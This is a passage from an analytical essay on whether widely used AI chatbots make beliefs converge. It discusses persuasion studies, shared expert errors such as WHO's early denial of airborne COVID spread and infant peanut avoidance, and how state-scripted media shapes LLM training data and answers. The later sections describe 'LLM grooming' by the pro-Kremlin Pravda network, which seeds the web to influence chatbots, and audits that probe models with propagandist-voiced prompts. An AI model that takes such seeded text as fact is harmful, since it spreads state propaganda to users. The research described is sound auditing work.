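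But convergence is harder with political opinions, and the experiments described so far mostly concern people who already had a view. People ask about medicines, tenancy law and the fall of Rome because they don't know the answer. They have no old belief to average with the AI's answer, so w may be close to 1. Even people who have already made a judgement sometimes adopt the AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw an AI's judgement. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer about a third of the time, even though they could see the faces and the AI was biased.

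Distrust of AI protects people less than one might expect. People who trusted AI more did change their minds further in the conspiracy experiments, and putting Grok's name on a fact-check made the two parties respond differently. But telling people in advance that an AI would try to persuade them didn't protect them, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive. Partisan distrust would matter most for convergence, because if one side believes the chatbot and the other ignores it, the gap between them can widen.

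The sceptics' best argument is that the effects of persuasion fade. In the British follow-up, 2,782 people rated the policies again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate follow-up, AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable either.

How much forgetting limits convergence depends on how often people return to a subject. Suppose the people arguing about the bypass ask the chatbot again every ten months, and 85% of the change in their views fades in between. Before each new conversation, the gap would have returned to about 57 of the original 60 points. If they asked every month and forgot at the same steady rate, the gap would settle at about 27 points. This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful.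 Velez and colleagues surveyed people every week and found no sign of the effect building up.

Forgetting also matters less when people can look the answer up again. Someone who has forgotten what a chatbot said about a medicine will probably ask it again and get much the same answer. A society could therefore depend on a shared answer that few of its members remember.

### Measuring the spread over time

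No study seems to have measured whether people's beliefs grow more alike as they use AI over months or years. DeliberationBench measured how much opinions varied, but only before and after a short conversation. Velez and colleagues followed people for eight weeks, but mainly studied average shifts.

A study that could settle the matter would recruit people who seldom use chatbots and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would use an ordinary chatbot with memory off, another would use the same chatbot with memory on, and the researchers would pay the third to use none. Every few months for two years, everyone would answer the same questions about health, history, the economy and politics. The researchers would measure the spread of answers within each party, the gap between the parties and the share of correct answers. If chatbots make beliefs converge, their users' answers would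 vary less than those of the third group, though this might well happen only with memory off.

The study would have to be large. If answers follow a bell curve, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a fraction f in the standard deviation needs about

(2.8 / f)²

people in each group. That is about 3,100 people for a fall of 5% and almost 20,000 for a fall of 2%, although asking many questions would reduce the number. The people without chatbots would also read articles written with AI and talk to friends who use it, so their beliefs might converge too. Giving chatbots to some whole towns and not to others would reduce this problem but make the study more expensive.

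Some of the questions should be ones that the leading chatbots all get wrong in the same way, such as the 172 about writing systems that four models all missed. Chatbot users might become more accurate for many reasons, such as reading more or following the news. But if they moved towards an obscure mistake that the chatbots share, and people without chatbots did not, the chatbots would almost certainly be the cause.

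## Would anyone notice a mistake that experts and AI systems share?

Researchers could catch the four models' 172 shared mistakes about writing systems because they had an answer key. A technocratic mistake is an honest error by the recognised authorities that policy relies on, so the answer key usually contains the same error, and a model that repeats it is marked correct.

The definition leaves out lies, such as the Soviet account of Katyn, and errors by one expert that most of the profession rejects, such as Didier Raoult's faith in hydroxychloroquine. Williams concedes that expert opinion is often wrong, but the question here is how experts find out. Nobody can give an example of a mistake that everyone still shares, so the evidence has to come from mistakes that somebody eventually noticed.

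### "NOT airborne"

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on Twitter that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne". It said the virus travelled in droplets "too heavy to hang in the air", and it called the opposite claim misinformation (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022, *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*). WHO's advice was to stay a metre apart, wash hands and disinfect surfaces. If the virus builds up in the air of a closed room, those measures do much less good than ventilation, well-fitting masks and meeting outdoors.

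WHO gave its reasons the next day in a scientific brief, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). An analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. Laboratory researchers had found the virus in airborne particles for up to three hours, but they had made the particles with a machine that doesn't reproduce a human cough. Air samples from some patients' rooms had contained no trace of the virus.

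None of this was foolish, but the Chinese cases were weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who falls ill after sitting beside a patient may have caught a droplet in the eye or breathed the virus in, and a case report seldom shows which. Jimenez and colleagues trace the habit of assuming that droplets are responsible to Charles Chapin, an American health official who was fighting the old belief that bad air causes disease. In 1910 he judged airborne transmission very unlikely. Doctors then thought it negligible for every major respiratory disease until researchers demonstrated it for tuberculosis in 1962. Even after that, doctors mostly accepted a disease as airborne only if it clearly spread to people in other rooms.

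Anyone could have checked one part of WHO's message with a formula from physics. In still air, a small drop of water falls a height h in a time of

t = 18μh / (ρgd²)

where d is the drop's diameter, μ the viscosity of air, ρ the density of water and g the acceleration due to gravity. WHO's brief classed particles bigger than 5 to 10 micrometres as droplets. From a height of 1.5 metres, a drop of 100 micrometres lands in about five seconds, but one of 10 micrometres takes about eight minutes. That is long enough to drift across a room, and evaporation makes it longer. The formula doesn't show how much virus such drops carry or how many people they infect, and most of the dispute was about that.

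The main dissenters came from outside hospital medicine. The Australian air-quality scientist Lidia Morawska gathered 36 experts and sent WHO a petition on 1 April 2020, as she, Bahnfleth and colleagues recount in *Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission*. WHO replied on 16 April that airborne transmission was "predominantly opportunistic" and mainly limited to certain medical procedures. The group turned the petition into an open letter, which two journals rejected. One referee argued that cases were falling in many countries that had done nothing about airborne spread.

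A third journal published the letter on 6 July, with the support of 239 scientists in 32 countries. Three days later WHO acknowledged that airborne spread in crowded indoor places could not be "ruled out". That first concession had taken three and a half months. According to the timeline *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, WHO first called the virus's spread "airborne" on 23 December 2021, after nearly 21 months. Reports of outbreaks in choirs, restaurants and other badly ventilated places had accumulated until the droplet account no longer fitted them, and no single experiment settled the matter.

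Much of this history comes from the dissenters, and several people signed both Morawska's account and Jimenez's. But The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error it made* reports that WHO's outgoing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, also came to think that WHO should have acknowledged airborne transmission much earlier "based on the available evidence". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* similarly says that Britain's guidance for hospitals was flawed because it did not properly consider airborne spread.

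If chatbots had been as popular in April 2020 as they are now, a bus driver who asked one whether the virus was airborne would probably have got WHO's answer, because graders prefer answers that a reference work supports. WHO's talk of misinformation would have given companies another reason to train their models against the dissenting view. A journal referee who asked a chatbot for a second opinion would have got much the same answer. This would have been worst during the three months when the petition was making no progress.

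A careful chatbot with web search could have done better, because WHO's own brief recorded the disagreement, which its tweet left out. Near the end, the brief noted that the American and European disease-control agencies recommended airborne precautions for any care of COVID-19 patients.

Chatbots would probably have helped once the guidance changed. Jimenez and colleagues note that neither WHO nor the US CDC publicised its changes through press conferences or major campaigns. People who had learned to scrub their groceries could easily have missed a revised web page, but a chatbot that read the page would have given the new wording to everyone who asked. It would also have passed on the CDC's confusion in September 2020, when the agency acknowledged airborne transmission on its website and then removed the statement three days later.

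### Peanuts

Britain's Department of Health advised in 1998 that children from allergy-prone families avoid peanuts until age three, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk children in 2000, according to EBSCO's *Consumption of Peanut Products During Infancy*.

The advice not to give babies peanuts seemed like common sense, and the mistake was hard to notice. Peanut allergy kept rising in Western countries, which looked like a reason for more caution. If every parent had followed the advice, nobody could have compared babies who ate peanuts with babies who didn't.

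*Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* describes how British researchers noticed in the mid-2000s that peanut allergy was far more common among Jewish children in Britain than in Israel, where many babies ate a peanut snack called Bamba. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* reports a tenfold difference. This suggested that feeding babies peanuts helped prevent the allergy, but it couldn't prove it, because the children's lives in the two countries differed in other ways too.

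A randomised trial could. For the LEAP trial, Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*, enrolled 640 babies aged four to ten months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. They excluded babies who already reacted strongly to peanut in a skin test. Chance decided which babies would avoid peanuts until they were five and which would eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week. *Prevention of Food Allergy* gives the share of each group with a peanut allergy at age five:

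| Skin test at the start | Avoided peanuts | Ate peanuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reaction | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| All children | 17.2% | 3.2% |

The overall difference is 14 percentage points, so feeding peanuts to about seven of these high-risk babies (1/0.14) prevents one allergy. The benefit for an average baby would be smaller.

The authorities had dropped the old advice in 2008 and 2009 because nobody could show that avoidance worked. Parents had no good reason yet to do the opposite. The LEAP results came out in February 2015, 17 years after the British advice, and *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* followed.

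A popular chatbot in 2002, had one existed, might have done the most harm in Israel. Wright and colleagues found that today's models lean towards English sources, and a chatbot with the same lean could well have given the Anglo-American advice to a parent in Tel Aviv who asked about peanuts. If enough Israeli parents had then stopped giving their children Bamba, the difference between the countries would have shrunk, weakening the clue that led to the trial.

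It could also have hindered the trial itself. Healio's *LEAP* (2015) dates the start of enrolment to December 2006, while the advice to avoid peanuts was still in force. The researchers therefore needed permission to give high-risk babies peanuts against official advice. An ethics committee would presumably have been harder to persuade if its AI adviser had repeated that advice.

On the other hand, somebody might have found the pattern years earlier by asking a model to compare infant diets and allergy rates across many countries. From 2008, parents could also have learned from a model that the authorities no longer supported the old advice. But no model could have provided the trial's result before the children turned five.

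### When everybody hears the same bad news

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has shown how honest researchers can get stuck on the wrong answer because they communicate too well. He set out the idea in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and developed it in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), where his example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study of stomach tissue failed to find bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, and they were right.

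In Zollman's model, researchers choose between two treatments. In each round, they each treat a batch of patients with whichever treatment they currently think is better. They see their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to, then update their beliefs by the rules of probability. A treatment produces evidence only while somebody uses it, so if everyone comes to prefer the worse one, nobody will find out that the other is better.

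A simplified version shows why links matter. Everyone knows that an old treatment cures 50% of patients. A new one cures 55%, but its cure rate is unknown. Ten researchers each try the new treatment on 20 patients and continue with it only if it cured at least half of the patients they have heard about.

If all ten researchers share their results at once, they have results from 200 patients. The chance that fewer than 100 recover is about 7%, and in that case all ten abandon the better treatment for good. If they see only their own results, each has a 25% chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten give up is about one in a million. Usually seven or eight carry on. If each researcher also sees results from one or two others, those who gave up will hear about later successes and can return to the treatment.

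This safety makes the group slower to reach the right answer. With full sharing, there is a 93% chance that everybody is using the better treatment after one round, while without it about a quarter of them are wrong at first. In Zollman's simulations, too, groups with few links between members took longer to settle but were right more often. Stubbornness had a similar benefit, because researchers with strong opinions kept testing after bad results. But few links and stubbornness together were harmful, because the group could take far too long to agree.

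*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, later varied the numbers and found that having fewer links between researchers helped only when the problem was hard, with two nearly equal treatments, small batches and few researchers. In the example, with 200 patients each instead of 20, the chance that the pooled results mislead everyone falls from 7% to about three in a million, so the researchers may as well share everything.

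An AI system that everybody consults is close to the fully linked network. It could tell every researcher in a field, and the people who fund them, about one early failure. Given Rosenstock and colleagues' findings, that should worry people who study small effects with small samples, as in much of nutrition and education research, more than people who study large effects.

It also matters whether the system passes on data or only conclusions. Zollman's researchers see each other's data, so they can tell that 95 cures out of 200 is only weak evidence against a treatment. "Trials found no benefit" sounds much stronger, and someone who hears only that can't tell that another small trial might reverse the conclusion.

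A shared adviser could instead suggest that different laboratories try different things. Companies would have to design it to do that, though, because a researcher who asks which treatment is better wants an answer to that question.

People in the knowledge-collapse models stop looking because an easier source is available. Zollman's researchers are willing to keep looking, but the evidence they share has misled them.

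### Retracted papers and old guidance

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather points out in Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* that newly emerging answers start at a disadvantage because pretraining favours common ones. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that training for good average performance makes models somewhat worse at anything rare or new, and that a model may give no sign when it is handling such a case. Companies also retrain their largest models only at long intervals.

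Tests support this, at least for older models. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues had GPT-4o mini assess 217 papers 30 times each. Journals had retracted the papers, or the papers had other serious problems, but none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When the researchers asked about 61 claims from the retracted papers, the model endorsed them about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o mini is a small model, and it apparently couldn't search the web to check.

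*Facts Fade Fast* (2025), by Juraj Vladika and colleagues, tested more directly whether models rely on outdated medical knowledge. They collected 512 questions on which the verdict of systematic reviews had changed. All eight models tended to rely on the outdated verdict.

Models can also make a weak finding sound firm. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. For instance, "the drug was effective in these patients" can become "the drug is effective". The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise, and the newer models tended to be worse. Of the models' tendencies, this one would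 do the most damage in Zollman's hard cases.

All of these models are now well behind the best, and retrieval should fix part of the problem. But the model has to search, and the search has to find the retraction notice ahead of the many pages that still cite the paper, or the new guideline ahead of old advice that is still online.

Users can often find the disagreement by asking for it. Hausfather points out that asking for competing explanations, or for the evidence against a hypothesis, tends to produce a different answer. That helps someone who already suspects a controversy but does little for a new parent who asks when a baby can have peanuts.

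No one seems to have a good measurement of how fast today's chatbots take up a reversal in expert advice, even though it would be easy to make. Medical bodies announce in advance that they are revising a guideline. Researchers could ask the leading chatbots the same plain question every day from three months before the change until a year after it, with search on and off, and count the days until each one gives the new advice.

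### Checking the experts

Page is much more hopeful about what AI does to experts' mistakes. He likens experts to firms that have market power because customers can't easily compare their products. An expert can oversell a claim because checking it is too much work for the audience, but a chatbot makes checking easy.

Raoult's work suits the argument well because its faults were visible. Page recounts that Raoult's first hydroxychloroquine study did not assign patients to treatment at random, and that its analysis left out several treated patients who did badly. A later study followed 80 treated patients and had no control group. A patient with no medical training can see why that is a problem once somebody points it out.

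In the spring of 2020, Raoult and Morawska were both established scientists who disagreed with the official advice. A chatbot that followed most authorities would have rejected both, rightly in Raoult's case and wrongly in Morawska's. To tell them apart, it would have had to weigh their evidence. Page grants, with politics in mind, that models absorb the leanings of the educated professionals who wrote much of their training text. This could also apply to medicine, since the same professionals wrote the infection-control manuals.

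Models can weigh some kinds of evidence. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers at first counted as wrong because they differed from the human solutions, which turned out to contain the errors.

So a model can disagree with experts, be right and convince them. But this is unusually easy when the dispute is about a calculation, because two people who get different answers can go through the steps until they find the one where they differ, and then one of them has to give in. Any aerosol scientist or competent model could have shown WHO in this way that a drop of 10 micrometres doesn't fall quickly. How many infections such drops cause had to be judged from messy outbreak reports, which people could interpret either way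 for months.

The peanut question was harder still. A model with access to everything published by 2000 could have shown that there was little evidence for avoiding peanuts. That would have been useful, and AI could check thousands of other official recommendations in the same way. This is probably the best version of Page's argument. But the model couldn't have shown that eating peanuts protects babies from the allergy, because nobody had run the trial.

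Checks need to be quick and inexpensive because many alarms will be false. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 official recommendations are wrong, and a model flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It will flag 18 real mistakes and 98 sound recommendations, so about five in six of its alarms will be false. A few specialists could work through all 116 in a month or so and find the 18 mistakes if each could be checked by calculation. But if each needed a trial like LEAP, checking them would take decades and a great deal of money, and the authorities would meanwhile have good reason to ignore the list.

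A layperson with a chatbot is in a worse position than those specialists. They can't rerun the trial or inspect the patients' records, so they have only a fluent argument that the experts are wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people are poor at telling when a persuader is making things up.

### Who sits on the committee

The writer Cory Doctorow (2026), in *The actual epistemic crisis*, thinks the trouble began long before AI. Nobody can check every food additive, roof joist and anti-lock brake, so people rely on expert agencies, which are supposed to hear all sides, weigh the evidence in public and keep out anyone with a conflict of interest. He argues that laypeople who can't judge the science can still judge this process. For example, they don't need to be virologists to see whether former drug-company executives run the drug regulator.

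Doctorow thinks the agencies have failed by that standard. Companies grew large enough to capture their regulators, and after the opioid scandal people had reason to doubt drug firms and the officials who oversee them. He strongly supports vaccines and got vaccinated, but says trust in either group was not the reason.

If he is right, a chatbot that draws people back towards official expertise restores their trust without restoring the reasons for it. The company behind the chatbot is also a large business that has to worry about its own regulators.

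His argument fits the two cases only in part, because an agency that nobody has captured can still make a technocratic mistake. Nothing in the peanut case suggests that anyone had captured the authorities, who were cautious but wrong. In the airborne case, Jimenez and colleagues think the cost of better masks and ventilation may have played a role, but they put more weight on a century-old idea that specialists had stopped questioning.

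But his advice to look at the process would have worked rather well in 2020. According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, WHO relied largely on an expert group made up mostly of hospital clinicians, who knew about things like wound care, where droplets and handwashing matter most. Throughout 2020 the group engaged only to a limited extent with evidence on how particles behave in air. A newspaper reader could have understood that a panel on how a virus moves through air should include people who study air. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* recommends much the same remedy, a guidance body that includes experts in the science of viral transmission as well as clinicians.

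Chatbots could be good at finding out who sat on a committee, what they had published and who paid them, because the work is tedious and other people can verify the answers. This would give the public a reason to look harder at a piece of advice without anyone having to trust a chatbot over WHO.

### Asking a model that doesn't know the ending

Asking today's models whether they would have agreed with Morawska is no use, because their training text includes the outcome of the dispute. To find out, researchers would have to train models only on text from before a reversal in expert opinion, and then ask those models about the dissenting view.

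For COVID-19, three models' training text might stop in late March 2020, late July 2020 and April 2021. For peanuts, it might stop in 2000, 2006 and 2014. The researchers would ask each model an ordinary question ("Is the virus airborne?"), then ask for the strongest case against the official view, and then ask how likely that view was to be wrong. If a model gave the official answer to the ordinary question but made a good case for the dissenters on request, it would have the knowledge, but only the few users who asked for the opposing case would see it.

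The test must also include dissenters who were wrong, like Raoult. Otherwise, a model that rated every dissent as probably right would do best. A simple score is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen dissent that proved right than to a randomly chosen one that proved wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. With 30 dissents of each kind, a model whose true score was 0.7 could easily score anywhere between 0.57 and 0.83, so the researchers would need a long list of dissents.

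Researchers would also need to compare the models with people, for example by using specialists' published opinions from the same month. If the models beat the specialists, a society that consulted the models would have corrected its errors sooner. If the models gave nearly every dissenter the same tiny probability of being right, consulting them would have slowed correction.

The model can pick up later knowledge during training. Web pages with old dates can contain later edits, so the text would have to come from archived copies. Post-training is a bigger problem, because the people who grade answers today know that COVID-19 is airborne and will reward a model for hinting at it. They would have to grade answers on unrelated subjects instead. Training a large model several times is also expensive, and a small one might fail through lack of ability, which would be weak evidence about the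 systems people actually use.

Work on this question could start with existing models. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained small models on text that stops at various dates between 1913 and 1946. Doctors in those years believed that tuberculosis spread mainly by droplets, and nobody had yet proved that it travels through the air. Somebody could ask the 1946 model how tuberculosis spreads, and then ask what evidence would change its answer.

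## How far state propaganda already reaches AI answers

Models repeat expert mistakes mainly because their training text contains those mistakes. A government's account of events can get into a model the same way. China's AI rules bind companies that serve the Chinese public, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't. But both companies train their models on text from all over the web, and the Chinese government decides much of what the Chinese-language web contains.

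*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) follows this route through six linked studies. They mainly concern state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government has scripted or selected, whether or not readers can tell. The researchers had two collections of this text from China. One held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022, many from commercial papers, that matched scripts sent out by the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping.

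### Scripted news in the training text

Nobody outside OpenAI can search its training text, so Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many AI companies use. The Chinese part of CulturaX has about 189 million documents.

They looked for shared sequences of five words. If one document contains m different sequences, another contains n, and they have k in common, the similarity is roughly

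k / √(mn)

Any pair of documents scoring at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two documents of 500 sequences each would need to share 100 sequences to match, and human checkers who saw such pairs generally suspected copying.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the same rate. Pages that named political leaders or institutions matched at rates from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the name.

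The matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is lopsided because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is still large.

AI companies could have removed state-coordinated text from their data before training. To check whether they had, Waight and colleagues took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave commercial models the first ten words of each and measured how closely the models' continuations matched the rest. The models got between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly right, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web. The researchers estimated that the state-media phrases were less predictable than the comparison phrases, so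 the models had probably seen them in training rather than guessed them. But reproducing a phrase doesn't show that the text affects the opinions a model expresses.

### Training a model on more of it

The ideal experiment would train a large commercial model twice, once with the state's text and once without it, and compare the answers. Nobody outside the companies can do that, which is the main reason none of the six studies is decisive by itself.

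As a substitute, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a fairly small model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each trained on a different set of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages of similar length from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated text

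They saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, used the same English examples to teach every copy to answer questions, and asked the copies 144 questions about China. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original Llama's. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was judged more favourable almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese, compared with the 50% expected if the extra training had no effect.

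Training on the scripts made the model's answers more favourable to the government than training on ordinary Chinese web pages or unscripted news articles. Those two comparison sets also made the answers more favourable, but neither Chinese writing in general nor the events in the news can fully explain the scripts' effect. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripts answered that China is a democracy.

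The gap between scripted and unscripted news probably understates the government's influence, because the government controls both. Independent Chinese-language journalism would have been a useful fourth comparison.

The implications for ChatGPT are less clear. The last text a model is trained on influences it most, and here the state's text always came last. Llama 2 was also so weak in Chinese that a few thousand articles could easily have had more effect than they would in a commercial model.

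The extra training affected answers in Chinese most, with smaller effects in Japanese and Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. This suggested a way to test whether commercial models had learned from the same kind of text. If they had, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both English and Chinese. They translated one answer in each pair so that nine research assistants could compare the two without knowing which had come from the Chinese question. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 wasn't simply more favourable about everything in Chinese.

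When a language model judged the answers, it picked the Chinese one between 69% (Claude Sonnet) and 88% (Claude Opus) of the time. The result also held for real questions about Xi or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT, half asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work. Any slant in those answers can end up in text used to train later models.

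The gap could have causes other than censorship. People who write in Chinese may sincerely think better of China's government than people who write in English do, and companies may post-train their models differently in the two languages. The experiment with Llama makes the government's scripts a plausible cause but can't rule out these others.

The sixth study looks beyond China to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so one government can control much of what people write in it. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language favoured the people in power, compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those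 in English or slightly less so. This suggests that national pride alone doesn't explain the pattern, because it would also have led to flattering answers about Finland in Finnish. The pattern generally disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages.

This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from Finland in other ways. Many are poorer and have less text online. If official websites make up much of the online text in Tajik, a model could learn the government's view without any censorship.

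State control of the media, the paper's explanation, would account for all of these results, whereas anyone who rejects it has to explain several of them separately. This is good evidence that the influence is real, but it leaves the size of the influence unclear. The percentages count how often one answer was more favorable than another, so a model could score 88% even if its answers were only very slightly more favorable.

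### What newer models do

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated them with newer ones. According to Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language is −0.89 in the newer models. Differences in press freedom would then statistically account for about four-fifths of the variation between countries (0.89² ≈ 0.79). *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, reports that all nine models tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions when used in Chinese. The makers of those three models have since released newer ones.

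The repeat excludes questions that a model refused in either language, which for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 23.8% of the total. Messing also reports that newer models complete far more of the state's phrases from memory. Some of that increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write four times as much, and that a match anywhere in the reply counted.

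Comparing a model's answers across languages can mislead. Because DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers already followed the official line, its Chinese answers were more favourable to China only 59% of the time, one of the results that looked reassuring. *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models' answers in the same language and puts V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China at about 40 times the average. At those odds, its answer would be more favourable than an average model's about 98% of the time (40/41).

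For the NewsGuard audit *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) asked 11 chatbots about ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of Mandarin answers and 24% of English answers. Stock propaganda phrases appeared in 18% of Mandarin answers and 7% of English answers. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence. When asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

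The overall gap is more reliable than the figures for single products, which are based on 20 answers per language. Meta AI's rise from 10% to 25% is a difference of three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The chatbots could also search the web, so the audit can't separate what they learned in training from what they looked up.

### Seeding the web on purpose

In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues say they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence models in the past. The Chinese scripts were meant for newspaper readers, and most are older than ChatGPT.

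The Pravda network may be a deliberate attempt to get propaganda into AI answers. It is a group of pro-Russian websites that pose as local news outlets in dozens of countries and languages. It writes almost nothing itself and republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) counts nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

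In March 2025 NewsGuard announced that ten chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that they repeated such claims in 5% of answers (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Misinformation Review, 2025). Only 8% of the answers cited a Pravda site, and most of those warned that the claim was unverified or disputed.

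Much of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard usually asks a chatbot about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and in the voice of a propagandist who wants help spreading it. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and failed to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false. Their own test included three famous falsehoods that the press had widely debunked, which would lower the average. It also asked only 13 questions, 32 times each, so its 416 answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Neither percentage estimates how often an ordinary user encounters Russian propaganda.

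All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were to the ten narrower questions, about details that hardly any reputable outlet had covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects with few good sources, rather than to successful grooming. Almost all of the 34 came from Microsoft's Copilot, which cited the network in roughly four in ten of its answers to the narrower questions.

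An article in Lawfare argues, though, that gaps and seeding can work together. Alyukov and colleagues reason that grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of questions. But search engines have better pages to offer on stories that the BBC and Reuters have covered, so even a successful campaign would show up mostly in the gaps. A network that publishes millions of articles is well placed to fill them. The study's more useful finding is that the network has little chance of being cited unless a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject, which limits the harm.

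These audits also don't show whether the network has got into training text, its supposed target, because a chatbot that cites a Pravda page has found it by searching. The network could enter training text indirectly, since DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found its sites among Wikipedia's sources. But nobody has checked training text for Pravda articles as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese scripts.

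Newer audits show mixed results. In April 2026 Claude, until then the best performer in NewsGuard's tests, repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to ordinary questions and cited Russian state-affiliated media in all three, though the sample was small. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of false news claims on all sorts of topics, so they don't seem especially prone to repeating Russian ones.

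NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the fairest test so far because it compared chatbots with ordinary search. NPR and NewsGuard turned 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran into 30 questions. Half were neutral, half assumed the story was true, and none were written in a propagandist's voice. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a story entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did worse than the links.

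According to one of the stories, the French magazine Le Point had reported that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally after treatment. The story came from a fake video with the magazine's logo. Claude repeated it in April, and in July Meta AI also attributed it to Le Point. Meta AI's answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation had turned up, and many readers would never have read that far.

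### One account per language

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, words its main ideas the same way each time, and writes in a language with little other text online and few speakers abroad. Turkmen fits this description well, but English doesn't, because no single government controls most of what people write in it. A chatbot's training text should therefore pull people who ask in Turkmen towards their government's account, while people who ask the same chatbot in English get a different one. Opinion could then become more uniform within a country and more divided between countries without anyone building a national AI system.

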